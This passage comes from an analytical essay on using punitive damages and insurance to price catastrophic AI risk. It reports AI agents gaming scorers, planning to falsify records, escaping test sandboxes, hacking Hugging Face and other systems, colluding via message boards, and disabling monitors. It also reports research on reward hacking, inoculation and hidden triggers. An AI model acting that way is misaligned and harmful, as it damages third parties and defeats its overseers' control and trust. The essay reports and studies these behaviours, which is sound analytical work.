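In agentic tests, the model carries out a task with tools such as email or a computer instead of just answering questions. These tests matter more for catastrophic risk because a system that can act can do more damage.

Suppose each remedy had the same effect on the uninsurable risk in the clinical trial as it had on misbehaviour in the experiments, and the award is again fixed at $10 billion. A developer that closed the loopholes would save $2 billion and remove $2 billion of risk, which is what the charge is meant to achieve.

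Inoculation would remove about $1.6 billion of risk if it worked 80% of the time. But customers would still receive code that only appeared to work, so they would sue as often as before, and a developer facing a fixed charge would save nothing. The developer would save the full $1.6 billion only if the court could tell that the risk had fallen and reduced the award to match. This is a serious weakness in a fixed charge, because inoculation is probably one of the cheapest precautions available, requiring little more than a change to the training prompt. Anthropic adopted it for its own models without any such charge.

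Safety training in chats has the opposite problem. If people sued only over what the system did in chats, this training would end the lawsuits and save the developer the full $2 billion, while leaving up to $1.4 billion of the risk in place. More accurate damages wouldn't help, because there would be no lawsuits in which to award them. Dubiński and colleagues note that developers usually already have data for this kind of training, which makes it a realistic version of the output filter in the clinical trial.

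Jose and Stastny also tried a remedy that backfired. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They hoped this would work like inoculation and carry over to later training. The model's answers to their questions suggested that it had accepted the idea, even under pressure. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. A developer relying on the model's answers would have thought the precaution had worked.

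The evidence for inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention that Golechha and colleagues at the AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it, though low rates of misbehaviour and wide margins of error in the experiments make that result hard to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of other kinds of bad behaviour in which inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

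### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

A remedy can also confine misbehaviour to situations that nobody thinks to test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers changed the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to three of them between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time, and those answers were not only about food.

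Mixing insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations produced the same pattern. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when it was instructed to format its answers like code. Further training on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, bringing the rate close to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding instruction.

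In inoculated models, the inoculation prompt or a harmless instruction that resembled it could trigger the behaviour. In one experiment, even an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes did so. Dubiński and colleagues think it would be impractical to search for every trigger without knowing what was wrong with the training data.

This could make small harms either more or less useful as a basis for the charge. If a developer's tests miss a problem, an injured customer may be the first to reveal it, and a lawsuit would give the developer a reason to look for the cause. But if the misbehaviour appears only in unusual circumstances, the chance of an incident would be low, and the correct award might be more than the developer could pay. A developer could also respond to a lawsuit by training the model to behave well in the circumstances of that case, without addressing the other triggers.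 The elasticity would then be close to zero, even though the injury and the larger danger came from the same fault.

The problem may be milder in real products. Dubiński and colleagues ran small experiments, usually training a model to copy answers that another model had written. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the rate of misbehaviour under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in the basic version and 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. Anthropic's training had both features, which may help explain why inoculation worked so well there. The researchers did not test full reward-based training of the kind Anthropic used.

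Even a reliable rate of misbehaviour would be hard to convert into damages. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single rate measures how much a model misbehaves but not in what way, and that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. A precaution might halve the rate by stopping the model from giving offensive opinions, yet leave it just as likely to sabotage safety research. The precaution's elasticity for offensive opinions would be high, but a court setting damages for catastrophic risk would need to know its effect on sabotage.

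## How a court would estimate the risk

The clinical trial example assumes a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. A real jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, using evidence from experts hired by each side.

### Adding up the paths to catastrophe

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests breaking the problem into specific paths to catastrophe. One path might be that the system helps somebody make a deadly virus, and another that it escapes its developer's control. For each path, one set of tests would estimate *c*, the chance that the system is capable of following it. Another set would estimate *w*, the chance that it would follow the path if it could. The court multiplies both by the harm, *H*, and adds up the paths:

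*N* ≥ (*c*₁ × *w*₁ × *H*₁) + (*c*₂ × *w*₂ × *H*₂) + …

The tests leave out any path that nobody thought of, so the sum is a lower bound as long as the experts don't overestimate the risk from the paths they include.

Weil gives no figures, so this example uses two invented paths to catastrophe. On the first, the system kills a million people, which is $10 trillion of harm at the value regulators place on a life. There is a 5% chance that the system is capable of this and a 0.1% chance that it would do it if capable. The second path ends in human extinction, which is $80 quadrillion of harm at the same value for everyone now alive. The corresponding chances are 1% and 0.01%.

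5% × 0.1% × $10 trillion = $0.5 billion

1% × 0.01% × $80 quadrillion = $80 billion

*N* is therefore at least $80.5 billion, and more than 99% of it comes from extinction, the path with the weakest evidence. *N* rises to $800.5 billion if the plaintiffs' expert persuades the jury that the 0.01% should be 0.1%, and falls to $500 million if the defence persuades the jury that extinction is impossible. A tenfold error about the million deaths would add only $4.5 billion. A court could leave extinction out and rely on firmer evidence, but it would ignore most of the expected harm that the charge is supposed to cover.

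### What tests can measure

Weil hopes that outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, could supply the estimates. Capability is the easier half to estimate, because testers can ask a system to carry out the steps of a dangerous plan in a closed environment and see how far it gets. Developers describe some of these tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. But they typically report scores on particular tasks, or whether the model has crossed some threshold of ability, and an expert would still have to turn that into a figure like 5%.

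The chance that a system would follow the path is much harder to measure because it is so small. By a standard statistical rule, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.01%. A thousand trials without a failure would only rule out rates above 0.3%. If the plaintiffs' expert used 0.3% for the extinction path, that path alone would come to $2.4 trillion.

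Even 30,000 clean trials wouldn't be enough to determine the risk. They measure how often the system misbehaves per trial, but the formula uses the probability that it ever follows the path during deployment. A system that misbehaves once in a million conversations would probably pass all 30,000 trials, then misbehave about 100 times in its first 100 million conversations.

The calculation also holds only if the system behaves the same way in use as in tests. A system that can recognise a test may behave well only when it is being tested. The usual test questions also revealed nothing wrong with the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous recipes.

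The chance of a catastrophe involving weapons depends on people as well as the AI system. Testers can find out how easily someone might get around the system's safeguards, but they can't find out how many people will try.

Weil also lists more general warning signs, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown, colluding with other AI systems and pursuing long-term goals. Several resemble items on Hanson's checklist. These signs would help a jury decide which of two systems was more dangerous, but Weil doesn't say how to convert them into a probability.

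Expert forecasts vary enormously. On AXRP, Daniel Filan said that many people put the chance of doom from AI above 10%, while Weil cited Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as someone who doesn't really believe in the risk. Those views are about AI in general, but a court needs the risk from one system. If 1,000 releases shared a 10% risk of extinction equally, each would carry a 1-in-10,000 chance, or $8 trillion of expected harm. If an expert put the total risk at 0.01% instead, the expected harm from each release would be $8 billion.

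Weil accepts that there may be no single correct estimate of the risk, and would let jurors choose any figure in the range a reasonable person should have reached. A judge could overturn their figure only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. Neither limit would constrain jurors much if respectable experts disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

### Judging the risk as it looked before release

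The court has to estimate *N* as of training or deployment, using the information the developer had or should have had. Under Weil's rule, the experts may use the incident to decide which paths to examine, but not to change their estimates of how likely those paths were.

Hindsight would distort the estimate in both directions. The injuries are evidence that the system was misaligned all along, which raises the estimate. But they also make a catastrophe from this system less likely, because the developer will now withdraw it. A court that took full account of the withdrawal would estimate the remaining risk at almost zero in every case.

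The rule matters even more when the court divides the award by *q*, the chance of an incident. Suppose training has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned system. Such a system is certain to injure patients and has a 2% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe. Before release, the chance of catastrophe is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%, so *N* is $2 billion as usual. After the injuries, everyone knows the system was misaligned, and the risk it posed looks like 2%, or $20 billion. The table shows what the developer would pay if it could afford any award.

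| Chance of catastrophe the court uses | Award if not divided by *q* | Expected payment | Award if divided by *q* | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as it looked before release | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 2%, as it looked after the injuries | $20 billion | $2 billion | $200 billion | $20 billion |

The developer's expected payment should be $2 billion, and two of the four methods produce that amount. Using hindsight and dividing by *q* each multiply the award by ten, because the incident had a one-in-ten chance of happening. The award would therefore be ten times too large if a court did both, and a tenth of the right amount if it did neither.

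Judging the risk in hindsight may therefore avoid the need to estimate *q*, but it fails if the system that hurt the patients was too clumsy ever to cause a catastrophe and the real danger was that the same training could have produced a cunning one. The court would see no catastrophic risk in the clumsy system and award no extra damages. Weil's rule, combined with division by *q*, would still charge the developer for the risk it took in training the system.

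Weil put the rule more loosely on AXRP. He said that a jury could update on the fact that the system had failed in a particular way, as long as it didn't update too much, because the failure could reveal what the developer knew or should have known. The two statements are compatible if the jury uses the incident only for this purpose. If an ordinary test reproduces the coercion in an afternoon, a reasonable developer would have found it and worried more. If the coercion appeared only because of an obscure quirk in one hospital's database, it is weak evidence of what the developer should have expected. Jurors who have just heard 100 injured patients testify may find it hard to keep to that distinction.

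He also said in the interview that he preferred lawsuits to a tax on AI models, partly because nobody can yet assess how risky a system is before its release, and the risk will be clearer once the system has done some harm. This is harder to reconcile with his rule, because *N* is an assessment of the risk before release and the rule excludes much of what the harm makes clear. Waiting for an incident still shows the court where to look, and it spares the court from assessing systems that never hurt anyone.

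### Whether developers would avoid testing

If juries were accurate, a rule based on what the developer knew wouldn't reward ignorance. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2%, and a test has a one-in-five chance of showing that the risk is really 1% and otherwise shows almost no risk. Without the test, *N* is $2 billion. With the test, *N* has a one-in-five chance of being $10 billion and is otherwise close to zero, so it still averages about $2 billion. Testing therefore doesn't raise the expected charge, and a bad result gives the developer a chance to fix the system before release.

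The problem arises if juries are lenient toward developers that didn't test for the risk. Suppose that without test results the plaintiffs could prove a risk of only 0.05%, so that *N* was $500 million. A developer that ran the test and released the system anyway would then quadruple its expected charge. It might also worry that a jury would believe its bad results and dismiss its good ones as public relations.

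The words "should have had" in Weil's definition are meant to close this gap. The plaintiffs' experts could take a saved copy of the system and run the test the developer didn't, and the court could charge the developer for the risk that test would have revealed. Weil suggests running such tests after an incident to see whether it could have been much worse. Under his rule, though, the experts could use only tests that a reasonable developer would have run at the time.

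That works for standard tests but not for new ones. A company that invents a better way to detect deception may produce evidence against itself, while a rival that never thought of it has nothing to hand over and no duty to have known. Negligence has the same weakness with precautions nobody has yet identified. A statute could reduce the problem by presuming a high risk and letting developers lower that estimate with good evidence, much as Weil would let them raise the threshold for uninsurable harm.

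### How much juries disagree

Juries might not reach similar awards even when they see the same evidence. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein 1998) studied how people set punitive damages for personal injuries. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade 1997) gives the details of the experiment in less technical terms. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and each person judged ten cases in which a customer sued a company. The cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the severity of the injury. Compensatory damages were always $200,000.

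One group of people rated how outrageous the company's conduct was from 0 to 6, a second rated how severely it deserved punishment on the same scale, and a third set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random, treated the median as the jury's verdict, and checked how well one set of juries predicted another. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For dollars it was 0.42, though it rose to 0.80 with juries of 30. In one case, the middle 95% of simulated awards ran from $500,000 to $15 million.

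Sunstein and colleagues blame the dollar scale. It has no upper limit and no reference amount, so two equally angry people can write down very different sums.

A follow-up study, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, formed 509 mock juries from 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona. Nearly all the juries had six members, and each discussed one of 15 cases for up to half an hour. Agreement between juries was 0.69 on punishment scores and 0.24 on dollar awards. Squaring the second figure implies that differences between the cases explained only about 6% of the variation in awards. Most juries that gave a company exactly the middle punishment score awarded between $200,000 and $5 million.

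Discussion also pushed large awards higher. In the five cases with the largest awards, the typical individual favoured $750,000 before discussion, and the typical jury awarded $3.7 million.

Exxon funded both studies, and as a large company it has an interest in limits on punitive damages. The studies also leave some doubt about real trials. Sunstein and colleagues discuss work by Eisenberg and others showing that actual awards follow a fairly regular pattern on a logarithmic scale, where going from $1 million to $10 million counts the same as going from $10 million to $100 million. They agree with that finding but point out that defendants pay in dollars, and awards that look regular on a logarithmic scale can still differ greatly in dollars.

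Weil's jurors would hear experts argue over probabilities and then apply a formula, whereas the mock jurors had to turn their anger into dollars with no guidance. The formula might supply the reference point that the dollar scale lacks. But few people have much intuition for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and confusing the two would change the award tenfold. Sunstein and colleagues doubt that jurors can or will do the calculations that deterrence requires, even for Polinsky and Shavell's much simpler multiplier. They suggest letting juries rate a case on a bounded scale and having experts convert the rating into dollars. For AI, jurors might choose among five levels of danger, with a statute setting the probability for each.

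### Whether the noise matters

Trout objects that a court's estimates would probably be ad hoc and highly variable, and would fail to use all the available information. He was writing about the correlation between small and catastrophic harms, but the objection applies at least as well to *N*. Weil replies that noise is tolerable as long as juries aren't systematically biased. Sunstein and colleagues accept the economic logic, since a company that can calculate its average liability doesn't need to know each award in advance. But they add that companies would waste money on the calculation, and that cautious managers might give up useful activities for fear of an extreme award.

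The mock juries raise a more basic problem, because unpredictable awards can be too high on average even when juries are as likely to err low as high. Suppose the right award is $2 billion and juries are equally likely to award ten times too much or ten times too little. Half of the awards would be $20 billion and half would be $200 million, so the average would be $10.1 billion, about five times the right amount. The limit on what a developer can pay would reduce this average. Discussion among jurors could add to the overcharge if it raised AI awards as it raised the largest awards in Phoenix.

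Even awards that are right on average can give developers too little reason to reduce the risk. In the Texas study, people who saw only one case, as real juries usually do, tended to rate it near the middle of the scale. If juries in AI cases did this too, they would undercharge reckless developers and overcharge careful ones. For example, if a typical award is $2 billion and juries set awards halfway between that and the true figure, a developer that cut its risk from $2 billion to $1 billion would still owe $1.5 billion. It would save $500 million instead of $1 billion. Sunstein and colleagues found this effect much smaller than the problems caused by asking juries for dollar amounts, and a jury could reduce it by hearing evidence about several AI systems, not just the defendant's.

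Trout's objection about unused information leaves out one advantage of lawsuits, which is that a court can order a developer to hand over its test results and internal emails, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have every reason to read them. But the court will still hear mostly from experts paid by one side or the other, whereas Trout would survey a large group of experts, most of them independent and with no conflict of interest.

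Weil argued on AXRP that uncertainty about the risk, if anything, favours liability over regulation, because a court only has to know how large the risk is, while a regulator also has to know what developers should do about it. He thought even a rough version of his scheme would prevent a good deal of harm. But a regulator can require an obviously worthwhile test without putting a dollar figure on the risk, and an error in the estimate that would barely affect that decision could change a damages award by billions.

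### Estimating elasticity

The court also needs to know how much precautions against the patients' injuries would have reduced the uninsurable risk. On AXRP, Weil asked how much spending $1 million on precautions would reduce the risk of the large harm if it reduced the risk of the small one by 20%.

Researchers could try to estimate the elasticity by training two versions of a system that differ only in the precaution, as in the experiments on reward hacking. They would measure how often each version coerces simulated patients and how often it tries something far more dangerous, such as disabling its monitor. If the precaution reduced coercion by 20% and the dangerous behaviour by 10%, the elasticity of the dangerous behaviour with respect to coercion would be 0.5.

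This is easier in one respect than estimating *N*, because only the percentage changes count. If a test overstates the rate of dangerous behaviour tenfold in both versions, the error cancels. But small percentage changes in rare behaviour take many trials to detect. If one version misbehaves in 1% of trials and the other in 0.9%, researchers would need about 150,000 trials of each to have a good chance of telling them apart.

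The result would also depend on the choice of precaution and on whether disabling a monitor in a simulation is a fair stand-in for catastrophe. Researchers could compare the common precautions before any lawsuit, so that a developer would know before release which ones a court was likely to credit.

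## The AI incidents of 2026 as test cases

The clinical trial is imaginary, but in 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) broke into the computers of several real organisations during tests. The damage was small and might have been much worse, so these incidents resemble the cases for which Weil designed his scheme. However, the main court actions that followed came from an advocacy group and two states, not from any organisation the agents broke into.

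### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models got out of the closed test environment, and between July 11 and 13 they took over parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live site. OpenAI reported in August that an internal research model it had never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

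The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said it had found no evidence of tampering with the models and data its users share. The agents reached no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

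Hugging Face's loss was therefore probably little more than the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. A rough sense of scale comes from Forlini (2026), *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, in which three experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's own investigation had cost $4 million to $15 million by early August. That is OpenAI's expense and not a victim's loss. But the harm was plainly compensable, since OpenAI could easily pay Hugging Face's costs if they were anything like that.

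A few others might have a claim. The agents used an outside organisation's user account to store files and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal as a base for the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to either platform, so these victims lost even less.

### What the agents were after

Two staff from the testing group METR and a scientist from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

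Many of these agents had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. They searched Hugging Face for clues to how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that finding these clues was a stronger motive than stealing the answers, whereas Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were looking for models, data and solutions from the test.

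OpenAI's lawyers could cite the agents' motive to argue for a low *N*. The agents were trying to pass a test and had nothing to gain from seizing power or hurting anyone. When they planned to falsify records of their actions, their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in.

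A plaintiff's expert would point to other findings. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of those active on the message board at its height quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A system that behaved the same way on a difficult real-world task might attack a hospital's computers as these agents attacked Hugging Face's. Cotra, giving her personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

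I doubt a jury would settle this from the motive alone. A narrow goal makes a system less likely to plan a catastrophe, but it doesn't limit the damage the system might do while pursuing that goal.

### Which repairs would matter

The elasticity depends on what OpenAI does to prevent another break-in. The table gives rough judgments, not measurements.

| Remedy | Effect on break-ins like July's | Effect on uninsurable risk |
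|---|---|---|
| Remove impossible tasks from tests | Probably large | Small, because real jobs can also turn out to be impossible |
| Seal the test environment better | Large, if the seal holds | Some during testing, but little once a released model has internet access |
| Monitor what agents do and write | Shortens them | Useful as long as the model can't evade the monitor |
| Train models to stay within their task | Probably large | Potentially large, if the training carries over to new situations |

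Under a fixed charge, OpenAI could save as much by removing the impossible tasks as by improving training, at a fraction of the cost. Its published plan goes further, covering security, monitoring, training and incident response, so it includes remedies that act on the shared cause.

Later events suggest that containment and monitoring have limits. California alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that OpenAI said in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If more capable models evade monitors more easily, monitoring could keep preventing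 small incidents while becoming less effective at preventing catastrophes.

### The facts a court would need

OpenAI has not published enough information for anyone to calculate *N* for the research model. A court would need to know how often the model overstepped its instructions on ordinary jobs, how much damage it could have done if nobody had intervened, and how OpenAI planned to use it or its successors. It would also want any internal estimates of the risk.

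Applying Weil's rule also requires asking what OpenAI knew, or should have known, at the time. By late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

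OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led it to act sooner, though it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The signs are strong evidence that a break-in was foreseeable but weaker evidence about catastrophe, which *N* depends on.

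The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, expects that the next organisation in this position will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. A jury in a case about a model trained in 2027 could reasonably assume that the developer knew about the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Breaches that only the developer could find

Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face attack and found similar incidents. It disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached the live systems of three organisations during security tests, as TecnoAndroid reports in *OpenAI, la California fa causa*. One model also uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

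The three organisations and the owners of the 15 systems are possible plaintiffs, and their losses were probably small enough for Anthropic to pay. The potential for greater harm is clear with the package, because the same act could have reached far more computers if the package had been popular. But the elasticity depends on why the models acted as they did. If they mistook real systems for part of the exercise, the main fault was in the test, and correcting it would do little to reduce the wider risk. If they knew the systems were real and attacked them anyway, the case is much closer to the one at Hugging Face.

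These breaches also show how much *q*, the chance of a judgment before any catastrophe, can depend on the developer's honesty. The owner of an infected computer may have no way to trace the package to Anthropic. Under Weil's scheme, a developer that searched its records could turn up evidence that made it liable for punitive damages, so the law would have to require developers to search or reward them for disclosing what they find.

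California alleges that OpenAI's agents also reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). One of the sites held health information. If nobody misused the data, the people it described may have lost privacy but no money, and each would have little reason to sue. The Australian government could claim the cost of its investigation. To judge the link with catastrophe, a court would need to know whether the agents understood that they had no permission to read the data and went ahead because it would help them finish their task.

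### Why the main victim did not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that he asked instead for complete records of the agents' activity and "$100 million worth of computing power" for people building security tools.

This was a sensible choice under present law. A lawsuit might have recovered the cost of the clean-up after years of litigation, and OpenAI was already paying for its own investigation and cooperating with Hugging Face. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer. In September, Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to the chipmaker Nvidia for $12.9 billion (Observer, *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly runs mostly on Nvidia chips, so Hugging Face's new owner would be suing a major customer.

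Weil's scheme would make a lawsuit far more attractive, because punitive damages would no longer depend on how much the victim lost. If Hugging Face had suffered all the compensable harm, it could claim all of *N* / *q*. An award at the $10 billion limit used in earlier examples would exceed three-quarters of what Nvidia agreed to pay for the company. Delangue's decision is therefore a poor guide to what victims would do under the scheme.

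But a single victim can also bargain away the charge. The developer would have to settle with 100 patients in the clinical trial but with only one company here, and that company might prefer computing power and a good relationship to years in court.

A similar difficulty arises when a developer quickly repairs the harm it caused. Developers should help their victims, but if a developer covers the whole loss within weeks, the victims may have no compensatory damages left to claim, and a court would have no award to add punitive damages to. A statute could solve this by letting victims claim punitive damages even after the developer has paid for repairs.

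The effect on *q* could be large. Suppose a system is certain to cause a small break-in, but only one in 50 such break-ins leads to a judgment. Then *q* is 2%, and a developer that can pay $10 billion can pay the full charge only if *N* is $200 million or less. If half of the break-ins led to a judgment, the limit on *N* would be $5 billion.

Near misses seem to be common. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But those were not 80 successful attacks, and many may have harmed nobody outside the company. They also can't all count towards the *q* of one system if they involved different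 models.

### Lawsuits without a victim's damages

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws. It claims the right to sue because it spent staff time and resources responding to the incident (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

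Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. He cited the attacks on Hugging Face, on RubyGems (a public library of code) and on an Australian government website, according to *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (National Law Review, 2026).

California's own suit followed on November 16. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. It wants the court to order safer testing, take any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added.

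A state can sue when the victims won't, which removes one obstacle to a judgment. But the penalties California seeks don't depend on *N*. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two entities, the total would be $400,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, the total would be $88 million. Either total would be the same whether the model's risk of catastrophe was one in a million or one in a hundred. The orders for safer testing could have much more effect, though they work like regulation and require the court to decide which precautions OpenAI should take.

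### Chatbots and suicide

The chatbot lawsuits have nearly the opposite features. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly discussing his plans with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for negligence and wrongful death in August 2025. The estate of Suzanne Adams filed another wrongful-death suit that December. At the end of the year, Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* (2025) that OpenAI had not yet offered a settlement or resolved a significant case.

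State governments have also sued. Florida filed suit in June 2026 on grounds that include negligence and strict liability. On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

The alleged harm is far more serious than anything that happened to Hugging Face, but a court can still set damages for a death, and OpenAI can pay them. The victims' families have strong reasons to sue and no business ties to protect. These cases would be the scheme's best source of judgments if a steady supply were all it needed.

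The link to uninsurable risk is much weaker. OpenAI could reduce the harm with age checks, parental controls or better responses to users in crisis, none of which would make an agent less likely to break into a computer. However, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may do so because its training rewarded it for pleasing people, much as the agents in July pursued a passing score. If so, better training might reduce both dangers. Even then, a company under pressure from these lawsuits would probably start with the cheaper remedies.

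The elasticity can vary even within this group. British Columbia, for example, has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A better system for spotting and reporting such users might also catch someone planning a much larger attack.

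These cases expose a weakness in Weil's published formula. Suppose one model causes $90 million of harm through suicides, with an elasticity of 0.05, and $10 million through break-ins, with an elasticity of 0.5. The average elasticity, weighted by damages, is 0.095, so the families would receive about 47% of *N* and the hacked companies about 53%. If the companies didn't sue, more than half of the charge would go uncollected. The court could make up the difference by counting only the families' losses, but the families would then collect all of *N* in cases that have little to do with catastrophe. OpenAI could escape the charge by preventing the suicides, which would be worth doing for its own sake, but nearly all of the catastrophic risk would remain.

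### Pauses that no court ordered

OpenAI changed its behaviour without waiting for a judgment. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. In August, it announced that it had paused AI training for two weeks and would adopt new security rules, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It later held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

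The prospect of paying Hugging Face a few million dollars in compensation can hardly explain all this. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the price. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% lower share price would mean a loss of $10 billion in value, as much as the largest punitive award in most of the earlier examples. Regulators were also asking questions, and OpenAI may have been alarmed by what its agents had done.

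Commercial pressure of this kind can work faster than a lawsuit, and it doesn't require a victim to come forward. But investors can respond only to what they know, and California says that OpenAI had made public only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. A developer can protect its share price by making its systems safer or by disclosing less. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so OpenAI had no chance to keep the intrusion quiet.

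## How insurance brings the charge forward to the decision to deploy

A developer might release a system however large the award could be if it doesn't believe the system could kill a million people, because it won't expect a jury to charge it for that risk. It might also do so if it expects no warning shots, and therefore no lawsuit. Weil accepted on AXRP that liability alone would do little to slow such a company. He would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, so that each release also depended on an insurer, which has a financial reason to avoid policies that lose money.

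### From a future award to a premium

An insurer that promises to pay a possible award wants money for the promise now. Suppose the clinical trial system has a 20% chance of an incident (*q*) and an uninsurable risk (*N*) of $2 billion, so the correct award is $10 billion. Assume that an insurer agrees with those figures, covers the whole award, and adds 25% to its expected claims for costs and profit. The premium is then

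20% × $10 billion × 1.25 = $2.5 billion

Covering the patients' ordinary compensation adds only $2.5 million.

Suppose the system would earn the developer $3 billion before damages or insurance. Six months of testing would again cost $200 million and halve the risk of catastrophe, which would lower the correct award to $5 billion. The developer's managers put the chance of an incident at 1%, not 20%. The table shows how the choice looks to them.

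| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before damages or insurance | $3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Punitive damages the managers expect | $100 million | $50 million |
| Expected profit without insurance | $2.9 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Premium, if cover is compulsory | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Profit with insurance | $500 million | $1.55 billion |

Insurance leads the developer to test the system first instead of releasing it now. The developer doesn't have to change its mind about the danger, because it only needs to compare two quotes. If the system would earn just $1 billion, the developer couldn't afford either premium and would hold the system back until more safety work made cover cheaper.

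### Cover that grows with capability

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes that the amount of insurance a developer must carry should increase with its system's dangerous capabilities. Before training, the requirement would depend on the capabilities the developer anticipated, and before deployment, on those measured in tests. He told the AXRP podcast that this could replace a yes-or-no licence. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do and require enough insurance to cover it, and the developer could go ahead if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford.

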